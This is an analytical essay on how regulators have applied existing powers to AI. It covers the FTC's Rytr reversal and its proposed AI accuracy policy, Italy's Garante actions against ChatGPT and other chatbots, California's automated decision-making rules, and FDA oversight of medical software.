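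The FTC argued that Rytr gave other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. It also argued that the tool was unfair, because it could flood the market with false reviews and had little or no legitimate use. The National Law Review reported that three commissioners voted for the case and two against. Rytr settled, agreeing not to offer any service dedicated to writing reviews or advertised for that purpose.

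Ferguson (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the theory would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers and anything else a person might use to write a false advertisement. SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, agreed, repeating Ferguson's list and warning of a chilling effect on the whole AI industry. Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, focused on unfairness. According to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*, both dissenters complained that the majority had not identified any actual harm.

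Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In his AI Action Plan that July, Trump told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the agency cancelled the Rytr settlement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first step under the plan. Rytr consented, so nobody involved had a reason to defend the old decision.

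The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* reviews the situations in which courts have punished a company for supplying the means of deception. In one case, a manufacturer gave retailers deceptive price lists. In another, Waltham Watch knew from complaints that other companies were using its name to make buyers think the watches still came from its Massachusetts factory. Courts have also accepted the theory for products that are deceptive by nature. The commissioners found that Rytr fit none of these situations. The 2024 complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of deception by any customer, or even that any customer had published a review. It also acknowledged a legitimate use, writing a first draft for an honest customer to edit. The commissioners rejected the unfairness theory as well because there was no evidence of injury.

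The commissioners were right about the evidence, but the comparison with pencils goes too far. They wrote that Rytr had not itself created deceptive marketing material, yet its software, unlike a pencil, composed the reviews, including details the customer had never supplied. If the FTC had found a customer posting a thousand invented reviews and had shown that Rytr knew, it would have had a much better case and could have left the honest uses alone.

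The settlement was also a weak remedy. Rytr could no longer advertise a review writer, but a general chatbot could still write the same review on request. The FTC had also just adopted a rule, in force from October 2024, that targeted the deception itself by letting the agency seek fines from businesses that knowingly bought or sold fake reviews. The FTC probably overreached both legally and practically in the Rytr case as brought, though no court ever ruled on it.

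The dissenters objected in part to the lack of a ruling. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to using settlements to obtain orders that a court would be very unlikely to grant. The FTC's notice of the proposed settlement reproduces the warning that even the risk of an investigation "can be enough to force some businesses to yield". Mashaw made a similar observation about agencies in 1979.

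Critics saw the reversal as a favour to industry. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* points out that fake reviews hurt small businesses as well as shoppers. But Ferguson had set out his objections ten months before the White House asked for a review of old orders, so he was not just following instructions. If the agency had no legal basis for punishing Rytr, that was enough to justify the reversal without citing innovation.

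### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

Trump's December 2025 executive order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter "truthful" AI outputs. The FTC missed the deadline by 16 weeks. On 1 July 2026, its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to publish a proposal and ask for comments (FTC, 2026).

Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving users if it steers its model towards an ideological or other aim they would not expect and does not tell them. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception, and the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing what it is doing. The further it departs from what they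 expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

If a company advertised a shopping assistant as impartial but secretly trained it to favour the company's own products, the FTC could sue under the 1983 test without any new policy. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports the proposal in cases like this. But he objects that the FTC infers one promise of accuracy from the whole industry's marketing, much of which is puffery, the vague boasting that reasonable customers don't take literally. A slogan such as "your brilliant new assistant" is not a promise about how a model will describe the causes of the Civil War.

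Free speech is another difficulty, raised in Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). Officials can't find a model's answer about history ideologically distorted without deciding what an undistorted answer would be. They don't have to make that kind of judgment to find that a detector is right only 53 per cent of the time.

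The claim about state law is weaker still. In the proposal, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, the commissioners argue that a law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" conflicts with Section 5 and is therefore invalid. That would be true of such a law, but it is difficult to find one. Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants and adjusts it to comply with a state ban on discrimination. If the developer tells employers about the adjustment, it has complied with state law without deceiving anyone. In a summary reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a clear disclosure may be enough.

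The main target is Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a lighter version in May 2026. The FTC suggested that federal law may override even this version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new law mostly requires companies to disclose information, so it is an odd example of a law that forces them to deceive people.

Congress did not write a general override of state law into Section 5. Jung (2026) made this argument in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* five months before the proposal, and his employer, TechFreedom (2026), repeated it in a letter that March. State consumer-protection laws have operated alongside the federal one for decades. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group usually sceptical of regulation, suggests that the FTC may only have meant that obeying a state law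 is no defence to a charge of deception. If so, the FTC is probably right, but the executive order called for more.

If the FTC tried to invalidate state laws on this theory, it would probably be overextending its legal authority. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. A policy statement does not bind states or companies, and since *Loper Bright*, judges have not had to accept the agency's reading of the law. In practice, the statement may worry companies that would otherwise comply with state law.

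The episode illustrates Kaplan's point about tools and descriptions. Trump objected to state AI rules and to what he considers ideological bias in AI models. The FTC's power is over deception, so its commissioners described anti-discrimination rules as a cause of deception. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes the irony that an order meant to reduce AI regulation produced an aggressive theory for regulating models.

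### Whether Section 5 could reach catastrophic risk

Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model that might help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The FTC's easiest case would be if the company had falsely said it tested the model for this danger, because officials could treat that statement like any other false claim.

Even then, they would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. The 1983 statement helps by presuming that explicit claims are material. But Mufarrige argued in March that promises about privacy may matter less when customers choose a product mainly for its price or function, and a company could say the same about weapons testing. A lawyer who buys a chatbot to summarise contracts may never have thought about such testing. Enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that openly said it had done no testing would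 have deceived nobody.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise, and the victims of an epidemic could hardly have avoided the harm. But if the harm hasn't happened yet, the FTC must show that it is "likely", which is difficult for a rare catastrophe. If releasing a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths, the expected toll is 1,000, which most people would call substantial. In a case about poor data security at LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC argued that a small chance of a large enough harm could qualify. A federal appeals court doubted this in 2016 because something with a low likelihood is not likely. In 2018 the same court threw out the FTC's order because it required reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order to make a frontier model reasonably safe would have the same defect unless the FTC could specify the tests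 and safeguards.

Another difficulty for the FTC is that someone other than the developer would commit the crime. That is not always an obstacle, since the FTC has sued companies whose carelessness let hackers steal customers' data. But in the Rytr order it rejected the idea of condemning a tool because someone might misuse it, and a developer's lawyers would emphasize that. They would also argue that Congress has never clearly asked a consumer-protection agency to decide which AI models are safe enough to exist. A similar objection succeeded in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

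The last problem is timing. Section 13(b) lets the FTC ask a judge to block a violation that is about to happen, so in theory it could stop a release. But the FTC would first have to learn of the danger, and Section 5 does not require developers to submit models for inspection. A model used only inside a company's own laboratories may have no consumers. The FTC could punish a developer for lying about catastrophic risk, and perhaps for ignoring a specific danger it knew about, but Section 5 is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow a release.

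### The change of administration

If the FTC as an institution were pulling AI into its jurisdiction, a change of leadership should have made little difference. It made little difference for ordinary fraud, where officials appointed by both presidents sued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Those suits look like the agency's normal work.

The disputed theories changed with the commissioners. President Biden's appointees, led by Lina Khan, used Section 5 against a tool that others might misuse. Trump's appointees abandoned that theory, then six months later proposed their own expansion, aimed at hidden ideology in AI models. Each majority interpreted Section 5 to suit its political concerns. The section's broad wording made both attempts possible, but it does not explain why they differed so much.

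Presidents are also likely to have more say over the FTC from now on. The White House used to avoid ordering the agency to adopt specific policies, apart from what IAPP's *A View from DC* calls "strong hints". In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners, as the July issue of *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) notes. Because a chairman can lose the job for declining an instruction, it will be harder to say that the agency is acting on its own initiative when it extends its existing powers in the future.

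Congress can also give the FTC a more specific tool. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, online platforms must remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Because Congress defined both the harm and the platforms' duty, the FTC does not have to argue that a fake nude is a deceptive trade practice.

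The agency's larger extensions of its authority ended when others intervened: Congress on children's advertising, the Supreme Court on refunds, and new commissioners on Rytr. Its present leaders say they favor restraint. *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids Privacy* (Coyer, 2026) reported that they planned to avoid writing AI regulations in 2026, and Mufarrige said in March that he was "no friend to sweeping, economy-wide rules" without evidence behind them. Four months later, however, the FTC proposed treating the marketing of every AI company in the country as making the same unspoken promise.

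## Privacy regulators in Italy and California

A European privacy regulator can act whenever an AI company mishandles information about people, whereas the FTC must first find customers whom the company has deceived or is likely to harm. AI developers handle a lot of personal information. They train language models on billions of web pages, many of which name people, and the models then generate new statements about those people.

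The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost anything a company might do with any information about an identifiable person. It applies when a developer copies a web page about a dentist in Turin to train a chatbot, and when the chatbot wrongly tells someone that she was once convicted of fraud. The developer needs a legal basis for using her data, such as her consent or a "legitimate interest" that her own rights do not outweigh. It must also tell her what it is doing and keep the data accurate. An Italian law article, *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, treats both the training data and the false statements as legal problems.

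A regulator can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to stop using people's data. For a general-purpose chatbot, which can hardly run without such data, this amounts to an order to switch it off.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and partial payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about this in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March its president, acting alone under an urgency procedure, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The four-member board ratified the order on 8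 April. OpenAI blocked Italian users.

The leak prompted the order, but the order mainly concerned four other findings by the Garante, which Liguori and Foco (2023) list in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes made wrong statements about people. OpenAI also had nothing in place to keep out children under 13, although its own terms excluded them.

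The Garante acted on its own initiative, without a request from any minister, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the action disproportionate. That April, Il Foglio (2023) commented that the Garante had reminded the public that rules for AI already existed in data protection law. The remark could illustrate Loevinger's law, but it was also correct, since the GDPR's definitions plainly cover most of what OpenAI was doing.

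The block was easy to get round. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the website GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a computer's location rose at the same time.

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for OpenAI after a video meeting with the company's managers. Six concerned privacy in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and let them object. It had to show new users a link to its privacy notice before they registered. It could no longer treat its contract with users as permission to train on their conversations, and had to rely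 on consent or legitimate interest instead.

The Garante also told OpenAI to let people correct false statements about themselves or, if this was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and offered a request form. The GDPR's accuracy rule fits the dentist's complaint well, but the correction the Garante ordered is hard to make. A company can type over a wrong address in a customer file, while a model's weights contain no entry for her that an engineer could edit.

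Two of the Garante's conditions went beyond privacy. OpenAI had to start asking users their age immediately and plan a system to verify the answers. The GDPR's rules on children's consent and built-in safeguards gave the Garante a basis for these demands. But the harm it described was that children might read answers unsuited to their development, which a chatbot could cause without ever having processed personal data. The Garante had described a child-safety problem in data protection terms, which fits the pattern Kaplan described.

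Age checks also tend to require more personal data. OpenAI proposed using an outside company, Yoti, which would examine an identity document or estimate the user's age from a selfie, without passing the data to OpenAI. The estimates had an absolute error of 1.79 years, too large to reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

The last condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante. OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave *La Repubblica* an interview with Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. It later called the plans for newspapers and television disappointing, and refused to let the company use the regulator's logo. Although the campaign was about privacy, the Garante was now supervising an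 American software company's media plan.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023, once OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions. The negotiation had taken about four weeks.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The inquiry continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly, and had failed to verify ages, report the leak to the regulator, or carry out the agreed campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period.

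The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court "did not find OpenAI innocent", according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Of OpenAI's ten objections, Judge Damiana Colla upheld the one about jurisdiction between regulators and did not examine the rest, including the one about the legality of the training.

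Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases and cooperates with the other national regulators. When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so any national regulator could act. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally charged the company but more than eight months before the Garante fined it.

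The Garante sent the Irish regulator the part of the case about violations it considered still under way and kept the part about those it considered finished. Colla held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, that pending cases move to the new lead regulator when a company sets up in the EU. The opinion concerns "mainly" continuing violations, and she took "mainly" to mean that it also covers finished ones. She also noted that other regulators had passed their OpenAI cases to Ireland.

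*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling on the *European Law Blog*, argues that "shutting the Garante out puts no one else in". Ireland may have no power to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. The critique also says Colla ignored the difference between finished and continuing violations. That is unfair, because she explained that relying on this difference would force a regulator to decide the merits before anyone knew whether it was competent. But she did not explain how Ireland could take over the finished violations. If it can't, a company could launch from outside the EU, break the rules in every member country, and then avoid a likely fine by opening an office in Dublin.

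The ruling means that the Garante exceeded its powers because, by November 2024, a different regulator should have been applying data protection law to OpenAI, not because the Garante stretched that law to cover AI. No court has yet decided whether the Garante's view of AI training was right.

### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

Eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT, the Garante blocked Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka that offers users a virtual friend or partner. The Garante warned that a program designed to affect people's moods could harm children and emotionally fragile adults. This concern had even less to do with data protection than the age checks for ChatGPT did.

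In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. The violations were more conventional. The EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"* lists the lack of a legal basis, poor information for users and inadequate safeguards among them. The Garante left the training of the underlying model for a separate inquiry. Luka has challenged the fine, according to a note on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

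The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. It asked what data the service collected, on what legal basis, and whether the data was stored in China, as Roberta Romano recounts on the website *Diritti Comparati*. The two companies behind DeepSeek removed their app from Italian app stores and replied that they did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to them. But people in Italy could still reach the service through its website, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, so the Garante concluded that the companies were offering it there. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls this limitation "definitive", although the Garante issued the order urgently, before finishing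 its inquiry.

Privacy law was rather well suited to the main worry about DeepSeek, which was that users' data went to China. The order targets the service that collects the data, so an Italian company can still run DeepSeek's published model weights on its own computers without sending anything to China. The order was still in force in March 2026. OpenAI had negotiated its return within a month, but there was little to negotiate with the DeepSeek companies because they denied that the Garante had any power over them.

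The Garante continued to regulate chatbots after the Rome judgment. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, whose service lets users talk to virtual characters, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI*, the reasons included inadequate privacy notices, a late risk assessment and weak protection for minors.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, has ruled more favourably for the Garante than the Rome judge did. The competition authority had fined Telepass, a road-toll company, for not telling customers that it shared their data with insurers. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled the fine because the competition authority never consulted the Garante. In June 2026 the Court of Cassation rejected the competition authority's appeal, although the consumer code does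 not expressly require such a consultation (Sarzana 2026, *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*). The case did not involve AI, but most consumer complaints about chatbots also involve personal data, so the Garante will probably have a say in many of them. In another ruling, reported in NT+ Diritto's *Sanzioni privacy, il termine di 120 giorni inizia dalla piena conoscenza*, the court held that the deadline for bringing charges starts only when the Garante has completed its investigation.

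### The same power in other countries

Agencies that leave a power unused are usually hard to identify, but the GDPR makes this easier. In March 2023, OpenAI had no base in the EU, and the data protection authorities of all 27 member countries had the same power over ChatGPT, but only Italy's blocked it.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations that spring. The Polish case began when a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. The EDPB set up a task force, which published only "preliminary views" in May 2024. By March 2026 no regulator outside Italy had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

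This is strong evidence against the idea that regulators cannot resist using a power they hold. It is weaker evidence that they showed restraint, because other regulators could wait and benefit from the changes Italy had obtained. After Ireland took the lead in 2024, they also had a legal reason to stop. Some may have wanted to act but been slow. Still, one regulator spent ten months investigating a chatbot instead of blocking it, which it would not have done if the power to block were irresistible.

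Ireland's regulator won concessions from Meta and X without fining them. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases the regulator applied its powers to personal data that companies were taking from their own users, which is close to what the GDPR was written to cover.

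The Cross-Border Data Forum credits regulators' pressure with improvements, including privacy notices and ways to opt out of training. The Forum is also right that informal deals leave other developers unsure of the rules, because an agreement with Meta does not establish what a start-up in Lyon may copy from the web.

### California's first drafts

In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and directed it to write rules giving people access and opt-out rights over businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology". The measure did not define the technology, so the agency had to decide how far its power went.

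The agency's first draft, in November 2023, covered any system that used personal information and computation to make a decision or to "facilitate" a human one. It would have covered software that scores a supermarket's job applicants, even if the manager choosing whom to interview gave the scores little weight. Critics said the definition could include a spreadsheet.

By November 2024, when the board voted four to one to begin the formal process, software had to replace human decisions or "substantially" facilitate them to be covered, for example by producing a score that was a key factor in the manager's choice. But the proposal was still broad. It covered important decisions about jobs, loans or housing, the profiling of workers and students, the tracking of people in public places, and advertising based on a person's behaviour, including a company's advertising to its own customers. It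 also applied to the use of personal data to train certain AI systems. Businesses would have had to warn people beforehand, let many of them opt out, and explain how the technology worked.

Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had paid for much of the campaign for Proposition 24, cast the dissenting vote. He thought the agency was going far beyond privacy. His objection suggests that industry was not solely responsible for the later cuts.

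### How the rules shrank

Agency staff estimated that the whole package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. Opponents repeatedly cited this figure, but it included the cost of cybersecurity audits and other duties. The rules on automated decisions accounted for about $834 million, less than a quarter.

Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the agency was turning a privacy law into a general AI law, at great expense. In February 2025 a group of state legislators wrote that the agency had no authority to regulate AI in general and should leave that to them. Governor Gavin Newsom warned in an April letter of unintended consequences and harm to California's lead in technology. By then Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led work on the drafts, and Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, had both left the agency. They had been two of the drafts'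 strongest supporters.

On 1 May 2025 the board agreed to narrow the rules. It removed behavioural advertising and every mention of "artificial intelligence", and dropped insurance and criminal justice from the list of important decisions. Most significantly, it narrowed the definition to technology that replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. The supermarket's software is covered only if nobody is involved in the decision. To count as involved, the manager must know how to interpret the score, consider it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to overrule it.

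Staff estimated that the narrower rules on automated decisions would cost $143 million in the first year instead of $834 million. They expected that about 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered by those rules would no longer have to comply. The estimated cost of the whole package fell to about $1.2 billion.

Privacy groups and unions replied that the agency was rewriting its rules to suit the companies it was supposed to supervise. They expected employers to avoid the rules by claiming that their software only gives advice. Unions had a particular interest because California's privacy law, unlike most other states', also protects employees and job applicants. The requirement that the manager have real knowledge and authority partly addresses this objection, since a manager who just clicked "approve" on every score would not meet it. But the employer first decides whether its manager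 qualifies, and a rejected applicant will seldom know what the manager did.

The board adopted the rules unanimously in July 2025, and the state office that reviews regulations approved them in September. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using covered technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the section on automated decisions, which caused most of the argument. Companies have until the end of 2027 to complete risk assessments for some older uses of data.

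### Stopping a regulator before or after it acts

OpenAI had to negotiate while its service was switched off in Italy, and it waited three years for a court to decide who should have judged it. California businesses had their say before the agency could enforce anything. That spared them the consequences of a mistake, but it also meant that both sides were arguing about predictions, including the $834 million forecast and the unions' fears.

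The two processes also favoured different people. In Rome, the judge had to give reasons and could consider only legal arguments. She could annul the fine but not make the Garante's demands more sensible. In California, anyone could comment, and officials could weigh practical objections that a court might have ignored. But the governor appoints two of the board's five members, so a letter from the governor was bound to count for more than one from a rejected job applicant.

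Both agencies backed down only partly. The Garante kept most of the changes it had won from OpenAI in 2023, and California still has unusually detailed rules on automated decisions.

### Correction or capture

Some of California's cuts seem to correct overreach by its privacy agency. Proposition 24 gave people a right to refuse advertising based on their activity across different companies' websites and apps. The agency had a much weaker legal basis for its proposal to also cover a company's advertising to its own customers, and for its rules on training AI, which could have applied long before anyone used the system to make a decision. Proposition 24 also told the agency to consider the effect on business and innovation as it strengthened privacy.

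The narrower definition is harder to judge. A manager who sees a low score may reject an applicant without much thought, even if the manager has read the file and could legally decide otherwise. The narrower definition therefore removed protection from many of the people the rules were supposed to help. But "automated decisionmaking" can reasonably mean decisions that a machine makes. The GDPR, which is generally considered strict, also limits its article on automated decisions to those based "solely" on automated processing.

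Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires both industry pressure and harm to the public. Industry applied plenty of pressure, and large advertising companies such as Google and Meta clearly gained. But elected politicians and the founder of the privacy campaign also objected, and most of the businesses that escaped the rules used software rather than developing AI. Most likely, the agency corrected the parts where its authority was doubtful, and political pressure, partly the result of lobbying, then pushed it further than the law required.

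Researchers could test this with the agency's internal records. The change would look like a correction if the agency's lawyers had advised against the broad definition before the lobbying began, but the case for capture would be much stronger if staff had defended the definition until the governor's letter arrived and then replaced it with wording from a trade association.

Legislators said that AI policy belonged to them, and in 2025 they passed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad. The veto suggests that he objected to the content of such rules as well as to the agency writing them, though he may have thought that the bill had the same faults as the agency's drafts.

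The best evidence about harm will come after January 2027. Investigators could then compare how often managers overrule the software at companies that claim an exemption for human involvement. If managers at most of these companies accept nearly every score, and applicants with similar qualifications do better where they can opt out, the narrower definition will have protected companies while harming the public. If managers regularly overrule the software, the agency was probably right to exempt those decisions.

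## The Food and Drug Administration and approval before sale

A company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine in the United States. The company pays for the trials and has to persuade officials that the drug is safe and effective. The FTC, by contrast, has to find a bad product already on sale and prove its case against the seller.

Approval before sale is the strongest kind of licence because a product stays off the market until an official approves it. If the evidence is weak or the office is short of staff, the official can wait while the company loses money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls this control over market entry the FDA's "big stick". If Loevinger was right, the FDA should have been among the first agencies to use this power on chatbots.

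### How the FDA got its power

Mashaw traces the FDA's growth to Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Agriculture Department, who produced his own evidence. After failing several times to interest Congress in toxic food preservatives, Wiley recruited twelve volunteers, his "poison squad", to eat meals laced with borax, formaldehyde and other common preservatives. In Mashaw's account the results convinced Congress, though historians also credit Upton Sinclair's novel about meat packing, *The Jungle*. The 1906 law banned contaminated food and, oddly given Wiley's interests, misbranded drugs.

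By 1933 the head of the bureau that enforced the 1906 law had persuaded an assistant secretary of agriculture that the country needed a better law, but the two could not persuade President Roosevelt. Within months of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths in 1937, Congress required companies to submit new drugs to the FDA before selling them. Mashaw thought this went further than the disaster justified, since Congress could have required companies to test their products and let the government prosecute those that did not.

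Under the 1938 law, though, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, distrusted the evidence for a sedative called thalidomide in 1960, she had to keep telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug explicitly before it could be sold, and required proof that the drug was effective as well as safe. Mashaw found the result ironic. The bill's sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, cared mainly about drug prices, but Congress removed most of the price provisions. The new test of effectiveness would have made no difference to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and which the FDA had never approved.

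Congress had ordered all this without giving the FDA the means to do it, so the agency stretched its powers to apply the 1962 law to the 100,000 to 250,000 drugs already on the market. A company could demand a formal hearing before losing an approval, and the FDA had only two hearing examiners, one of whom had spent nearly ten years on the definition of peanut butter. So the agency announced that only well-controlled clinical studies counted as evidence, however many doctors vouched for a drug. It also claimed the right to refuse a hearing to any company without such studies, and to decide, instead of the courts, which drugs needed approval. Mashaw thought all these claims were doubtful in some ways, but the Supreme Court accepted every one in 1973.

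### Cigarettes

For decades the FDA told Congress that it had no power over cigarettes unless the seller made health claims. In 1996 it reversed that position, with President Clinton's public support. The FDA's governing statute covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency reasoned that nicotine was a drug, that a cigarette was a device for delivering it, and that manufacturers knew nicotine's effects. It banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that appealed to children.

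The Supreme Court struck down the rules by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), reasoning that the FDA's authority over drugs and devices was a poor fit for tobacco. Drugs and devices must be safe for their intended use, and the FDA itself had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. The majority held that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that adults could go on buying it. The dissenters answered that the statute's words plainly covered nicotine and that the FDA could choose a milder remedy than a ban. The decision later became a foundation of the major questions doctrine.

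In 2009 Congress gave the FDA powers designed for tobacco. The agency can restrict marketing, and new products need its authorisation, but it may not ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. A new product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and an unsafe product can pass this test if it is better than what people smoke now. The 1996 rules are good evidence for Loevinger's law, since the FDA extended its power beyond the statute and only a court stopped it. Smoking was also doing enormous harm, and Congress had done little about it.

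### What makes software a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Officials judge this "intended use" mainly from the seller's labels, advertisements and other statements, so a product does not become a medical device just because someone could use it as one.

The same AI model can be a medical device in one product and not in another, depending on how each is marketed. Suppose a hiker describes a ring-shaped rash to a general-purpose chatbot, which answers that Lyme disease is likely and that a doctor can prescribe antibiotics. Its developer sells it for everything from essays to computer code, and warns users not to rely on it for diagnosis. Such chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. But if a start-up rents the same model and advertises it to hikers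 as LymeCheck, an app for finding out whether they have the disease, that app is a medical device, even if it gives the hiker exactly the same answer.

The start-up could avoid having LymeCheck classed as a device by selling to doctors instead. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some that helps professionals make decisions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the same document, lists four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from the body, must work from ordinary medical information, must make recommendations to a health professional, and must let that person check the reasons for them. A version of LymeCheck that turns a doctor's typed notes into a list of possible diagnoses, with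 the relevant guidelines, would meet all four. Letting the doctor upload a photograph of the rash for analysis would make it a device again.

These distinctions give sellers a reason to keep their claims vague. A start-up that says exactly what its product is for has to satisfy the FDA, while a developer with vaguer claims does not, even if its chatbot answers far more medical questions.

### Lighter rules in January 2026

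In November 2025 a committee of outside advisers met to discuss AI devices for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told them that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used the models for mental health. According to Mondaq, experts called for a clearer line between medical devices and "general wellness" products, which the FDA mostly leaves alone.

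Two months later, on 6 January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software and wellness products. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The wellness guidance describes which software is exempt and which low-risk devices the FDA will not pursue, according to Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026).

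The FDA still thinks the 2016 exclusion covers only software that offers options. The main change for doctors' software is that the FDA now says it will not enforce its rules against a program that gives a single answer if only one option makes clinical sense and the program meets the other conditions. It will therefore not enforce them against a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to accept the computer's suggestion.

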